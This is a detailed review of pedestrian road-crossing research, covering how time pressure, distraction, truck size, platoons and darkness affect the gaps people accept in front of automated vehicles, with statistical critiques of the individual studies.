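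All four traffic sequences contained several 3 s gaps, which makes it possible to compare how often hurried and unhurried participants accepted a gap of the same size. One sequence, for example, offered gaps of 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 6, 1, 1 and 6 s. Unhurried participants took the first 3 s gap they met 28% of the time, and hurried participants took it 42% of the time. In the fitted model, the timer multiplied a typical participant's odds of accepting a gap by 4.5, the same effect as lengthening the gap by about 0.3 s.

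The timer made almost no difference to how often participants accepted the most dangerous gaps. Nobody crossed in a 1 s gap. When a sequence opened with a 2 s gap, participants took it 3 times out of 120 without the timer and 4 times out of 120 with it.

People in a hurry accept smaller gaps, at least when the gap is borderline. Morrongiello, Corbett and colleagues (2015) also found riskier crossing under time pressure in an experiment with children and adults, reported in *Using a Virtual Environment to Study Pedestrian Behaviors*. Tian and colleagues cite this study among the earlier evidence for smaller gaps.

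Participants also accepted smaller gaps when they were distracted but not in a hurry. In one distraction task, they searched a grid of arrows on a phone for the one pointing up. In the other, they listened to a series of numbers and had to repeat the number before the latest one. The changes in the first four rows are relative to crossing with no extra task.

| | No task | Timer | Phone task | Number task |
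|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of accepting a gap | – | 4.5 times | no clear change overall | 1.5 times |
| First step | – | 0.18 s earlier | no clear change | 0.07 s earlier |
| Time to cross | – | 0.10 s shorter | 0.06 s longer | 0.07 s longer |
| Margin in a gap of the same size | – | 0.28 s larger | 0.09 s smaller | no clear change |
| Crossings with a margin below 0 s | 20.7% | 9.9% | 19.6% | 18.2% |
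| Crossings with a margin of 0 to 1.5 s | 28.9% | 44.3% | 34.0% | 36.4% |
| Crossings with a margin above 1.5 s | 50.4% | 45.8% | 46.4% | 45.4% |

People who were listening to numbers accepted slightly smaller gaps and then walked more slowly, both of which reduced their safety margin. A few people doing the phone task crossed in a 4 s gap after letting a 5 s gap go by, presumably because they were looking at the phone when the longer gap opened. The mental effort of keeping track of time might explain part of the timer's effect, but probably only a small part, since the number task had a much weaker effect on gap choice and slowed people down, while the timer sped them up.

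### When a timer creates no hurry

Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022), in *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions*, found that participants spent about as long on the pavement and on the road whether or not an AV displayed a timer. The 18 participants wore headsets and saw an AV that had already stopped to let another pedestrian cross. In one of two conditions, five circles on its hood disappeared over 5 s to show when it would drive on.

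This result is compatible with the Leeds findings, because the vehicle was standing still and nobody had to choose a gap. The timer may also have put little pressure on participants. To save space, the software multiplied every step by 1.7, so someone walking at an ordinary 1.4 m/s moved through the virtual street at 2.4 m/s. At that speed, crossing the 1.8 m pavement and 6.5 m road takes 3.5 s. Participants started somewhat further back, but many could probably have crossed within the 5 s without rushing. They also knew that the AV had an emergency brake.

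Colley and colleagues point out that participants had no incentive to cross quickly. Participants rated the crossing as less mentally demanding with the timer (6.0 against 8.4 on a 20-point scale), and several praised it for telling them how long they had. With only 18 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

Dhoke and Choudhary made the hurry more explicit in *Can Time Pressure Compromise Pedestrian Safety?*. They first recorded how long each of 60 people took to walk a virtual route through a junction with traffic lights. They then gave the same people 10% less time and told them to imagine running late to see a friend, and finally gave them 20% less time and told them to imagine being late for a lecture. A countdown stayed on the screen in both cases.

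| | No time pressure | 10% less time | 20% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait before crossing | 4.4 s | 1.9 s | 1.5 s |
| Average crossing speed | 0.99 m/s | 1.10 m/s | 1.12 m/s |
| Crossed on a red signal | 55% | 62% | 68% |

To save 10% of their walking time, people need to walk 11% faster, which is how much crossing speed rose at the first level of time pressure. Saving 20% would need a 25% increase, but speed rose by only 13%. It seems people could not walk much faster, so they had to save the remaining time by waiting less, including at red lights. The experiment did not measure accepted gaps, but it suggests that people under a tighter deadline shift from harmless ways of saving time to risky ones.

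The studies differ because Colley and colleagues put a clock in front of people who had no reason to hurry, while the Leeds team told people to be quick, and Dhoke and Choudhary set each person a time limit they could not meet at their normal pace. However, none of these participants lost anything by being late. Someone about to miss the last train has a much stronger reason to take a short gap, so the Leeds figure of 0.3 s should not be treated as an upper limit.

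### Impatience after a long wait

Waiting did not make the Leeds participants more willing to cross. Those who had already refused a gap of 3 s or more accepted a 3 s gap 9% of the time, compared with 32% for those who had not. Much of this difference arises because the people still waiting are the choosiest. But even after adjusting for each participant's baseline willingness to accept a gap, having refused an equal or longer gap reduced the odds of acceptance by about a quarter. Tian and colleagues suggest that people compare each gap with those they have refused and are reluctant to accept one that is no better.

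The effect of time pressure did not visibly grow during the wait either. Among people who let the first 3 s gap pass, 13% of both the hurried and the unhurried took a later 3 s gap. If the timer had gradually made people accept shorter gaps, the hurried figure should have been higher. The timer seems instead to have lowered the minimum gap they would accept from the start. A small increase could still have gone undetected, because more of the hurried people had already taken a gap and those who remained were probably choosier. The traffic sequences also lasted about a minute at most, and real waits can be longer.

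These findings do not fit well with the usual claim that people accept smaller gaps the longer they wait. Traffic may explain some of that pattern. On a busy road most gaps are short, so people wait longer and end up crossing in a short gap, whether or not they have become impatient.

In another part of their experiment, Colley and colleagues made the wait more extreme. Their 18 participants faced a two-lane road with an endless stream of AVs that travelled at 50 km/h and signalled that they would not yield. The AVs in each lane were at most 40 m apart, so a new one arrived at least every 2.9 s. Each participant crossed three times, and an AV had to make an emergency stop in all 54 crossings. The average time on the pavement fell from 25 s in the first run to 18 s in the third.

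Impatience may explain why people stepped out at all, but not why they did so sooner each time. By the third run, they had twice seen the AVs brake for them, and their trust ratings had risen. One participant said they would cross in real life too because "the vehicle would stop anyway", but 11 of the 18 said they would wait. The cars in the Leeds simulator never slowed down, so people there had no chance to learn to step out early and rely on the cars to brake.

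### Smaller gaps, but the same average margin

A smaller gap is more dangerous only if the pedestrian does everything else as before. The first pedestrian in the earlier example had a 2 s margin in a 5 s gap. If the same person starts after 0.2 s and walks at 1.8 m/s, a gap of about 4.1 s leaves the same margin:

4.14 − 0.2 − (3.5 ÷ 1.8) ≈ 2.0 s

This pedestrian has accepted a gap almost a second shorter without giving up any margin. Something similar happened in Leeds, on a smaller scale. The counts and average margins that Tian and colleagues published for each gap size give these figures:

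| Gap | Share of crossings, unhurried | Share of crossings, hurried | Mean margin, unhurried | Mean margin, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.6% | 0.8% | −0.31 s | −0.36 s |
| 3 s | 37.0% | 48.9% | −0.01 s | 0.29 s |
| 5 s | 28.5% | 22.9% | 1.53 s | 1.76 s |
| 6 s | 15.3% | 12.0% | 2.40 s | 2.57 s |
| 7 s | 16.9% | 14.1% | 3.22 s | 3.53 s |
| 8 s | 1.7% | 1.3% | 4.04 s | 4.14 s |
| All crossings | 100% | 100% | 1.41 s | 1.40 s |

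The average accepted gap fell from 4.8 s to 4.4 s, but the average margin hardly changed. Hurried people accepted more short gaps but made up for the lost time by starting earlier and walking faster. The earlier start contributed more. The countdown at the port also reduced the accepted gap by more than the margin.

Time pressure also changed the spread of safety margins, which the average does not show. In 3 s gaps, the share of crossings that were "near-collisions", where the car would have reached the crossing line before the pedestrian reached the far pavement, fell from 54% to 18%, which is why near-collisions halved overall. But more people used 3 s gaps and fewer waited for a comfortable one, so the share of crossings with less than 1.5 s to spare rose from 50% to 54%. Tian and colleagues conclude that time pressure made crossing less safe, but this depends on the threshold used. Hurried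 crossings were slightly worse with a limit of 1.5 s and much better with a limit of zero.

"Near-collision" is also a strong term, because the team again timed each crossing until the pedestrian reached the far pavement. At the Leeds pace of roughly 1.2 m/s, a pedestrian was clear of even the widest vehicle about 0.7 s before then, if the vehicle kept to the middle of the lane.

The margin does not show whether a pedestrian can still speed up. A person strolling across with 2 s to spare can walk faster if they have misjudged the car. Someone with the same 2 s who is already walking as fast as they can cannot, and a stumble would delay them just as much. People who cannot walk faster at all, such as many older pedestrians, cannot make up for a smaller gap, so a deadline is more dangerous for them than the Leeds averages suggest.

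### Less looking

Hurried people may also take smaller gaps because they pay less attention to the traffic. In Dhoke and Choudhary's experiment, the share who turned to look at the signal before crossing fell from 65% without time pressure to 53% at the first level of time pressure and 36% at the second. The share who did so while crossing fell from 65% to 38% and 30%. The share who looked at traffic before crossing fell from 47% to 38% at both levels, but this difference could be due to chance.

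The result for looking at traffic while crossing is harder to interpret. The published percentages are 66%, 52% and 69%, so people looked about as often under the highest pressure as under none. Yet the regression shows a very large drop under the highest pressure, with an odds ratio of 0.18. The table may have swapped the "looked" and "not looked" figures for that condition. Reversing them would give 31% and an unadjusted odds ratio of 0.23, which is close to the regression's estimate.

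A bigger problem is that everyone did the three conditions in the same order, from no pressure to the most. By the last one, participants had already walked the route twice and may have looked less because they knew the junction.

Researchers at Coventry University in England and Deakin University in Australia published a virtual reality experiment in 2026 in which 30 people crossed in front of an AV. The AV was a small car or a lorry, 40 or 80 m away, going uphill or downhill, in sun or mist. One group was under time pressure and the other was not. Hurried participants decided about 47% faster, crossed 30% faster and fixated on the AV 91% less.

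Deciding faster left hurried people less time to look at the AV, but that explains only part of the drop. If the 91% reduction refers to total looking, they looked 9% as much in 53% of the time, which is about 80% less per second.

In the second session, though, participants started to cross 31% earlier than in the first and fixated on the AV 59% less. They also had 56% fewer skin conductance responses, which are brief changes in sweating that accompany arousal. Practice, much like time pressure, therefore led to quicker starts and less looking. Practice cannot explain the time-pressure result from the Coventry and Deakin team, who compared separate groups, but it might explain the one from Dhoke and Choudhary. A quick start and a brief glance are also poor evidence of recklessness on their own, since people who have learned what to expect behave the same way.

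Faster decisions also don't show whether people accepted smaller gaps. Suppose an AV is 40 m away and approaching at 30 km/h, so that it will arrive in 4.8 s. Someone who takes 2 s to decide and then steps out has 2.8 s left to cross, while someone who decides 47% faster has 3.7 s. Both have accepted the same initial gap. To find out whether a deadline makes people accept smaller gaps, researchers need to know how often each group crossed ahead of the AV and how far away it was when they did.

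Among the road conditions, the team highlights the slope; people were more cautious when the AV was coming downhill. A larger study by the same two universities is more informative about vehicle size and weather. Coventry University reports that the study's 281 participants were more likely to cross in sunny weather and when the vehicle was smaller and further away. The port experiment could not show whether time pressure weakens this caution around lorries and in mist. That would require measuring the lorry and mist effects separately for each group, and with about 15 people per group, the effects would have to be large to be detected.

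In *'I did it because…'* (2026), the team also interviewed participants, who watched a video of their own crossing and explained what they had done. Their reasoning differed between road scenarios and between experimental groups, and it revealed gaps in what the AV communicated to them. The researchers recommend that AVs signal their intentions in ways people grasp intuitively. Intuitive signals matter more if a hurried pedestrian only glances at the vehicle. The interviews can show which considerations people remember, but people who watch a video of a choice they made in a second or two may well give reasons that played no part at the time.

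The Leeds data allow a more direct test of whether hurried people misjudge gaps because they pay less attention. Inattention should make people accept more short gaps but also reject more long ones. The phone task had this effect, as acceptance rose less steeply with gap size than it did without a task. By contrast, the timer made participants more willing to cross at every borderline gap, but they distinguished short gaps from long ones as sharply as they did without it. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure changes how people respond to traffic, not how they perceive it. However, the result would be the same if hurrying made every gap look 0.3 s longer, so a constant error in perception remains possible.

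### Whether risk counts for less or delay counts for more

If hurried people see the traffic about as well as anyone else, they must be accepting a smaller safety margin to save time. In the Leeds sequence with three 3 s gaps in a row, hurried participants who took the first gap finished crossing with about 0.3 s to spare on average. Waiting for the 6 s gap would have left them about 2.6 s, but would have kept them at the kerb for at least 9 s longer.

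The choice can be written as a rule. A pedestrian crosses now if

(extra chance of being hit) × (how bad that would be) < (extra wait) × (cost of each second)

A deadline could make people accept smaller gaps in two ways. The claim that urgency overrides risk implies that they give less weight to being hit. Computer models that include a penalty for time instead assume that they give more weight to each second of waiting. Halving the weight of an accident has exactly the same effect on the choice as doubling the weight of a second, so researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart from accepted gaps alone, however many they record.

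Hurried people still seemed concerned about risk. They almost never took the 2 s gaps, and they adjusted their pace to the danger, crossing 0.63 s faster in 3 s gaps than in 7 s gaps, compared with 0.60 s faster without the timer. Part of the difference in pace between short and long gaps arises because fast walkers are more likely to accept short ones, but there is no sign that the hurried group cared less about risk.

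Tian and colleagues describe the earlier starts and faster walking as a way to compensate for smaller gaps. This is doubtful, because hurried people gained about as much margin in 7 s gaps, where they had over 3 s to spare, as in 3 s gaps, where they needed it. They had instructions to be quick, so the extra margin may be a by-product of haste rather than a precaution.

Ratings of danger would be better evidence, because they don't depend on how much people mind waiting. In the port experiment, the countdown barely changed how dangerous people rated a crossing, which fits the idea that time pressure makes people mind the delay more without changing how they judge the risk. But people gave those ratings after the crossing, and someone can rate a crossing as dangerous without caring about the danger.

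The evidence supports the claim that hurried people accept smaller gaps, but it is mixed on whether this puts them in more danger and does not establish that they give less weight to risk. A different experiment could test this last claim by offering hurried pedestrians two places to cross that take equally long to reach and use, one with a 3 s gap and one with a 5 s gap. The safer place would take no extra time, so people who merely mind delay should choose it as often as they do without a deadline. If they chose it less often, urgency would have reduced the weight they give to risk.

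## Vehicle size: why people want a larger gap before a truck

In the port experiment by Che and colleagues, people accepted gaps about 12% longer before large vehicles. There are two main explanations. A truck may seem to arrive sooner than it will (the size-arrival effect), or people may judge its arrival correctly but be more afraid of being hit by it.

Petzoldt, Ngoc and Bogda, in *Time to Arrival Estimates, (Pedestrian) Gap Acceptance and the Size Arrival Effect*, trace two explanations for the larger gap to earlier work. DeLucia described the size-arrival effect in 1991, using simple objects unrelated to traffic. Das, Manski and Manuszak suggested in 2005 that pedestrians consider the "expected cost of an accident", which is higher for a bus than for a rickshaw. Greater fear of trucks would be reasonable, since Che and colleagues cite reviews that found a heavy vehicle is 40–50% more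 likely than a car to kill a pedestrian it hits, and Ye and colleagues cite crash investigations in which the death rate was about twice as high.

For the design of AVs, it matters whether people want a larger gap because they misjudge when a truck will arrive or because they are afraid of it. A display that showed the true time to arrival could correct a misjudgement, but it would not make a truck less frightening. If the size-arrival effect is the main cause, people will also tend to cross too close in front of very small AVs, which seem to arrive later than they do.

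### Six vehicles and two tasks

Petzoldt and colleagues were the first to measure both arrival estimates and crossing choices for vehicles of different sizes. They showed 27 students clips, each 2.4 seconds long, of a virtual truck, bus, van, motorcycle or one of two cars approaching at 30 or 50 km/h. The screen went blank when the vehicle was between 1.6 and 7.2 s away. In one task, the students pressed a key when they thought the vehicle would have arrived. In the other, they said whether they would have crossed when the screen went blank. They saw the same 96 clips in both tasks, and afterwards rated how large, dangerous and threatening each vehicle was.

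In general, the larger the vehicle, the sooner the students thought it would arrive and the longer the gap they wanted. For each student, the team calculated how closely the results for the six vehicles correlated with the size of their images on the screen. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival estimates and vehicle size | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Accepted gaps and vehicle size | 0.44 | 0.34 |

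Size therefore predicted the arrival estimates somewhat better than the crossing choices. The motorcycle seems to be the main reason. It was by far the smallest vehicle, but at 50 km/h the students wanted a longer gap before it than before either car, and at 30 km/h they wanted a longer gap than before one of the cars. They also rated it more dangerous and threatening than every vehicle except the truck.

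The motorcycle is the most useful vehicle in the experiment for separating fear from size, because it is frightening but small, while a truck is both frightening and large. At 30 km/h, the arrival estimates for the motorcycle fitted the size-arrival effect but the crossing choices did not, which suggests that fear influenced the choices directly. At 50 km/h, neither fitted, so the students may have wanted a longer gap partly because they thought the motorcycle would arrive sooner than its size would suggest.

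Fear could have caused that misjudgement. Petzoldt and colleagues cite experiments by Brendel and others in which people thought threatening pictures would reach them sooner than harmless ones. If the same is true of vehicles, a truck might seem to arrive early partly because it is frightening, so the two explanations would overlap.

Misjudged arrival may therefore explain some of the size effect, but the experiment does not show how much. In 2014, Petzoldt tested this explanation for the effect of speed by replacing the true gaps with each person's own estimates. The same students did both tasks in the size experiment, but its report does not include this test.

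The team also left out six of the 27 students because their critical gaps were too long to calculate. In at least one condition, these students refused every gap before the truck or the bus, even the longest (7.2 s). They reacted most strongly to large vehicles, so the published effect of size on accepted gaps is probably too small.

### When the estimates change but the choices do not

In another experiment, Beggiato and colleagues showed 42 people aged 18 to 75 real footage of a truck or a Smart car approaching across a parking area at 10 to 40 km/h. Participants thought the truck would arrive sooner, but overall they did not want a longer gap before it. *Gap Acceptance Study of Pedestrians Crossing Between Platooning Autonomous Vehicles* (Woodman, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants in this experiment accepted smaller gaps before the truck at speeds above 25 km/h.

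This result is difficult to explain if people choose gaps by estimating when the vehicle will arrive. The two tasks may measure different things. To estimate when a hidden vehicle will arrive, people must imagine the rest of its approach, and its size may distort that step. Someone deciding whether to cross at a given moment can rely on what they have just seen. Fear does not easily explain the result either, since a truck should be more frightening than a Smart. However, people may expect vehicles in a parking area to be ready to stop, which would make the truck less threatening.

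*Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 149 people watched a small AV modelled on a BMW i3 and a large one modelled on a Mercedes bus, and rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 7. The average was 3.59 for the small AV and 3.45 for the bus. This difference is much smaller than the effect of braking, which raised the average from 2.46 to 4.59. Size had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AV or how safe they felt.

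Yet participants found the bus much more threatening (3.99 against 2.77 on another seven-point scale) and more dangerous (3.81 against 2.79). They also rated it as closer, although both AVs were 11 m away when the video stopped. The fear and the misjudged distance might both make people more cautious, but participants' willingness to cross hardly differed between the two vehicles.

The experiment's design may explain this result. When the AV did not brake, it was still travelling at 30 km/h at the end of the video and was only 1.3 s away. Few people would cross in that gap, whatever the vehicle. When it did brake, it had slowed to 2 km/h by the end, and at that speed would have needed almost 20 s to arrive. Size should matter most when a gap is borderline, and neither of these gaps was. The experiment shows that size matters little when the AV's movement makes the decision easy, but it does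 not show how size affects the critical gap.

### How much longer the gap should be

The looming formula allows a more exact test. For a vehicle of width W that is T seconds away at speed v, the image grows at a rate of about W/(v·T²). Suppose that people cross only if this rate is below some fixed limit, c. The shortest gap they accept is then

T = √(W/(v·c))

Doubling the vehicle's width at the same speed increases T by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Someone who accepts a 5 s gap before a 2 m wide vehicle would want 7.1 s before a 4 m wide one. If people instead used the true time to arrival and feared both vehicles equally, the gap would not change.

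The port experiment used vehicles of these widths. The table also includes a rule under which people judge time correctly but allow for the extra 0.7 s they need to walk clear of the wider vehicle.

| | 2 m wide vehicle | 4 m wide vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed looming rate | 5 s | 7.1 s |
| True time to arrival | 5 s | 5 s |
| True time plus the longer walk | 5 s | 5.7 s |
| Port estimate (95% interval) | 5 s | 5.6 s (5.3 to 5.9 s) |

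The port estimate is far below the looming prediction of 41%, whether the published coefficient of 0.114 is on a logarithmic scale or in seconds, which is uncertain. The table treats it as logarithmic. If it is in seconds, the gap grew by only about 2%, which is even further from the prediction.

The limited range of gaps could have hidden part of a larger effect. For someone who wanted 7.1 s before a truck, only the last gap, of 8 s, was long enough, and the countdown made that gap unusable in two of the four truck scenes. But people who accepted 4 s before a small vehicle would have wanted only 5.7 s before a truck, and several gaps in the platoon were at least that long. The limited range therefore probably explains only part of the shortfall. If Che and colleagues measured gaps from front to front, correcting for the trucks' greater length could remove the size effect altogether, leaving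 even less for looming to explain.

People at the port therefore probably did not cross at a fixed looming rate. They may still have used looming in part, perhaps correcting for the size of a vehicle they recognised as a truck. Tian and colleagues fitted their looming model to cars of a single width, so their data could not test whether it predicts an effect of size.

The test does not show that fear is responsible either, because the fear explanation does not predict a particular number, though it is compatible with a small increase. Suppose that each extra second of gap cuts the chance of being hit to a tenth. A pedestrian who thinks being hit by a truck is twice as bad as being hit by a car would then need only 0.3 s more to offset the difference. The port estimate also almost exactly matches the extra time the longer walk takes, so people may have wanted a longer gap only because they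 had farther to walk. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how wide a vehicle looks without changing how far people must walk to clear it or how dangerous they think it is.

### 603 people and nine trucks

Ye and colleagues carried out the largest study of gaps between automated trucks. Of their 603 participants, recruited in China, 75% were men and 79% were under 35. The nine trucks in the video were 9.5 m long and 2.8 m wide, and drove along a single-lane road at 20 km/h. The average accepted gap was 5.35 s, and 10.11% of participants accepted 3 s or less.

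The last column of this table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many of the people still waiting took each gap.

| Gap | People who took it | Share of all participants | Share of those still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 5 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 3 s | 56 | 9.3% | 9% |
| 4 s | 86 | 14.3% | 16% |
| 5 s | 211 | 35.0% | 46% |
| 6 s | 140 | 23.2% | 57% |
| 7 s | 44 | 7.3% | 42% |
| 8 s | 50 | 8.3% | 82% |
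| 9 s | 11 | 1.8% | 100% |

The gaps only grew, and this order strongly affects the average accepted gap. Suppose each person has a fixed minimum and takes the first gap at least that long. In a rising sequence, someone with a minimum of 5 s always crosses in the 5 s gap. If the same eight gaps came in random order, the first acceptable gap would be equally likely to be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 s, so that person would cross in a 7 s gap on average. For all 603 people, the average would rise from 5.35 s to about 7.2 s without anyone becoming more cautious. If the longest gap came first, everyone would take it and the average would be 9 s.

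A rising sequence of gaps reveals each person's minimum, as long as that minimum is fixed. But some people may have let a few trucks pass to get used to them, or waited because they saw the gaps growing. The study cannot distinguish these people from those who thought a 4 s gap was too dangerous.

As in the port experiment, it is not entirely clear what the times measure. Ye and colleagues call them headways, which traffic engineers normally measure from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next. If Ye and colleagues did the same, each time includes the 1.7 s that a truck took to pass. The average gap between trucks was then about 3.6 s, and the "2 s" gap left 1.6 m of open road.

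Ye and colleagues found an average gap of 5.35 s. They argue that trucks make people more cautious, since this is well above the 4.00 s they attribute to *Analysis of walking speeds and success rates on mid-block crossings* (Figueroa-Medina, Valdés-Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a virtual reality study of 48 people in Puerto Rico. However, that study's summary gives 4.5 s, as does a table in the appendix by Ye and colleagues. The 4.00 s figure may apply only to the single-lane road, since the study also included a two-lane one.

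Even with the right figure, the comparison is weak. The road in Puerto Rico had a marked crossing, where people may expect vehicles to give way. Ye and colleagues left out a crossing because trucks in China must yield at one. The Puerto Rican participants also walked across, whereas the Chinese participants pressed a button. Speed could matter too, since the looming rule predicts that the average would have been 4.5 s if the same trucks had travelled at 28 km/h instead of 20 km/h.

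The order of the gaps is another problem. Participants in Puerto Rico watched about five gaps before crossing, and Ye and colleagues report the same number. If people in both studies let a similar number of vehicles pass, the average accepted gaps could differ because the gaps at that point in the sequence were different. Showing that trucks increase the accepted gap would require an otherwise identical platoon of cars, which neither study had.

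The counts also allow another check on looming. In the model by Tian and colleagues, a typical person is equally likely to cross or wait when the vehicle's image grows by about half a degree per second. A truck 2.8 m wide at 20 km/h reaches that rate 7.6 s before it arrives, so the model predicts that about half of the participants would refuse any shorter gap, but 90% accepted 7 s or less. This mismatch could be due to the trucks' size or to their low speed. The model was fitted at much higher speeds, and at 20 km/h it predicts a long gap of 6.3 s even for an ordinary car.

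### Perceived risk and trust

After the video, participants rated how dangerous the crossing was, how serious an accident would be, how alert the trucks made them and how much they worried that a truck might lose control. People who perceived more risk accepted longer gaps. The published standardized coefficient is 0.49, so someone whose perceived risk was one standard deviation above average would accept a gap about 0.7 s longer.

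Ye and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one factor's effect passes through another. Trust in automated trucks had no significant direct effect on the gap, but it had a small indirect effect through perceived risk. People who trusted the trucks more perceived slightly less risk, and people who perceived less risk accepted shorter gaps. Through this path, one standard deviation more trust shortened the gap by about 0.1 s. The same pattern held for people who often behaved aggressively and for those who often made "errors", a category that includes running across without looking when in a hurry. The indirect effect was larger for errors than for aggressive behavior, at about 0.24 s.

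In the abstract of the published article, Ye and colleagues go further, writing that perceived risk fully mediated the effects of behavioural tendencies and trust. But in the detailed results, considerate people accepted longer gaps mainly for reasons other than perceived risk, with a direct effect of 0.30 and an indirect effect of 0.12. Frequent rule-breakers accepted shorter gaps, and this effect was also direct. In the discussion, Ye and colleagues also misread the 0.30 as a gap about 30% longer. It is 0.30 standard deviations, or 0.43 s (8%).

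The link between perceived risk and accepted gaps fits both the fear explanation and the size-arrival effect. Someone who thinks a truck will arrive in 3 s when it is 4 s away will also say that crossing is very dangerous. Only the accident-severity rating clearly measures fear of the consequences, and the analysis combines it with the other ratings into a single score. Participants also gave the ratings after choosing a gap, so those who had let six trucks pass may have rated the crossing as dangerous to justify the wait.

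### What a platoon adds to a single truck

A pedestrian facing a single truck decides only whether to cross before it, but a platoon also offers gaps between vehicles. Woodman and colleagues studied crossing in these gaps with pods, which are small, slow AVs designed for town centres. They used a headset to show 28 people platoons of four pods. The pods travelled at 1 to 16 km/h, with equal gaps of 2 to 5 s between them. After each platoon, participants said whether they would cross between the pods.

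Some participants said that the pods were as tall as a van and hid the far side of the path, so they could not tell whether a cyclist or another pod was coming. One found the gaps "more imposing" than gaps between cars because the pods were tall and box-shaped. Trucks in a platoon would also block pedestrians' view of where they are going, which suggests another reason to be careful when crossing between them. The experiment had no low vehicles for comparison, so it does not show how much the blocked view changed the gaps people accepted.

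A platoon also gives people time to learn how the vehicles move. Participants felt more confident once the first pod had passed, because they then knew its path and could judge its speed. They said they became more likely to cross as the platoon went by, and some would have crossed in front of the last pod even though the road would have been clear a few seconds later. People may also have gained confidence as the trucks passed in the study by Ye and colleagues, but the gaps grew at the same time, so the effects of confidence and gap size cannot be separated.

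Fear can also make people cross sooner. Woodman and colleagues showed each platoon both on a road with a pavement and in a shared space with no kerb or markings. Nobody accepted a 2 s gap in either setting. The shares who accepted the longer gaps were:

| Gap | Road with pavement | Shared space |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 25% | 46% |
| 4 s | 49% | 63% |
| 5 s | 63% | 71% |

People felt less safe in the shared space, but they were more willing to cross there. Several said that without a kerb they felt exposed where they stood, so crossing seemed safer than waiting. In a place such as a container yard, fear of a large truck might likewise make people cross quickly to get out of its way. But participants seem to have seen all the road scenes before the shared-space ones, so growing confidence with the pods may explain part of the difference.

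Ye and colleagues recommend that trucks on main roads keep their gaps short enough to stop people from cutting in, since more than 99% of their participants refused the 2 s gap. Participants always met that gap first, after seeing only one truck pass, but Woodman and colleagues also found that nobody would accept 2 s, and hardly anyone did in the Leeds simulator, even in a hurry. With true gaps of 2 s, nine trucks of this length would block the road for about 31 s at 20 km/h. Most people would probably accept that, since 79% of participants in the pod study preferred a few vehicles close together to a spread-out platoon they could walk through, though some warned that people would get frustrated after more than a minute. However, if someone does step out, the next truck has very little room to stop.

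## Darkness: when night makes pedestrians more careful

Three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark, according to *How do pedestrians respond to adaptive headlamp systems in vehicles*, a study by the University of Iowa and Toyota. Drivers also see pedestrians less well at night, so this figure doesn't show that people choose worse gaps then. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing in the dark*, cite an experiment by Wood and colleagues in which drivers with dipped headlights, facing glare, recognised only 5% of pedestrians in black clothing. There are reasons to expect that darkness could lead pedestrians to accept either shorter or longer gaps.

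### Headlights in place of an outline

By day, a pedestrian sees the whole vehicle, and the road, kerbs and parked cars around it help to show how far away it is. At night, the pedestrian sees mostly a pair of headlights. The angle between them grows as the vehicle approaches, and this growth indicates the time to arrival in the same way as the growth of the vehicle's outline does by day.

But headlights are closer together than the sides of a car, so their looming is weaker. If a car 1.95 m wide has headlights 1.4 m apart, the angle between them grows 28% more slowly than the angle of the car's outline would. A pedestrian who followed the fixed looming rule and accepted a 5 s gap by day would accept a 4.2 s gap at night, without feeling any bolder. People at the port responded less strongly to wide vehicles than this rule predicts, so the real effect of headlights is probably smaller too.

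Lee and Sheppard also found in 2018 that an approaching vehicle with its headlights on can be easier to notice at night than by day, because it stands out against the dark. Someone who notices a car sooner has longer to judge it and may step out with more confidence. This should help most with distant vehicles. A car 3 s away at 30 mph is only 40 m from the crossing point, and a pedestrian looking up the road would rarely miss it by day or night.

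Darkness can also make pedestrians more cautious. It is harder to see whether a vehicle is slowing down, and pedestrians can't be sure that it has detected them. Those who feel invisible can't rely on the vehicle to brake if they misjudge the gap, so they need a longer gap that lets them cross even if the vehicle doesn't slow down.

### Crossing by day and by night in Leeds

Lee and colleagues tested 29 people aged 18 to 35 and 17 people aged 64 to 77 in the Leeds CAVE. Two cars approached at 25 or 30 mph, 3 or 5 s apart, and participants walked across between them if they felt comfortable. The second car kept its speed in half of the trials and braked to a stop in the other half. In half of the braking trials, a pulsing cyan light band around the windscreen showed that the car was yielding. Each person did 32 trials in a noon scene and 32 in a midnight scene, and the team varied which came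 first. The midnight scene had street lights, and the cars had their headlights on.

When the second car did not slow down, people crossed in 269 of 736 day trials (36.55%) and 248 of 736 night trials (33.70%), a difference of only 21 crossings. Yet the team's mixed model gives an odds ratio of 0.60 for night (95% interval 0.39 to 0.93), which suggests a much larger effect.

Both figures can be right because people differ enormously in how willing they are to cross. The model's published coefficients give the chance that a typical younger participant would cross in a 5 s gap before a car at 25 mph. This table compares that person with someone whose odds of crossing are 100 times lower and someone whose odds are 100 times higher:

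| Participant | Crosses by day | Crosses at night | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| Typical | 63% | 51% | 12 points |
| Very bold | 99.4% | 99.0% | 0.4 points |

The odds ratio is 0.60 in every row, but only the typical participant's behaviour changes noticeably, because the cautious one hardly ever crosses and the bold one nearly always does. Gap length also determined many decisions, since the odds of crossing were 480 times as high for a 5 s gap as for a 3 s gap. When most decisions are this one-sided, a real shift in willingness to cross barely changes the overall percentage. The odds ratio calculated from the raw percentages, which ignores differences between people and gaps, is 0.88.

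If the odds of accepting a gap rise steadily between 3 and 5 s, darkness had the same effect on a participant's decision as shortening the gap by about 0.17 s, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.31 s. At 30 mph, a car covers a little over 2 m in 0.17 s. The port experiment's estimate for night was roughly 0.3 s on a 5 s gap, so both estimates are small and in the same direction.

Even this small effect is less certain than the interval suggests. The model assumes that darkness changes everyone's odds by the same factor. If a few nervous people accounted for most of the 21 missing crossings, the result could be quite different with another 46 participants. The model also has no interaction between darkness and gap size, so it can't show whether people became more cautious or, like those distracted by the phone task, worse at telling short gaps from long ones.

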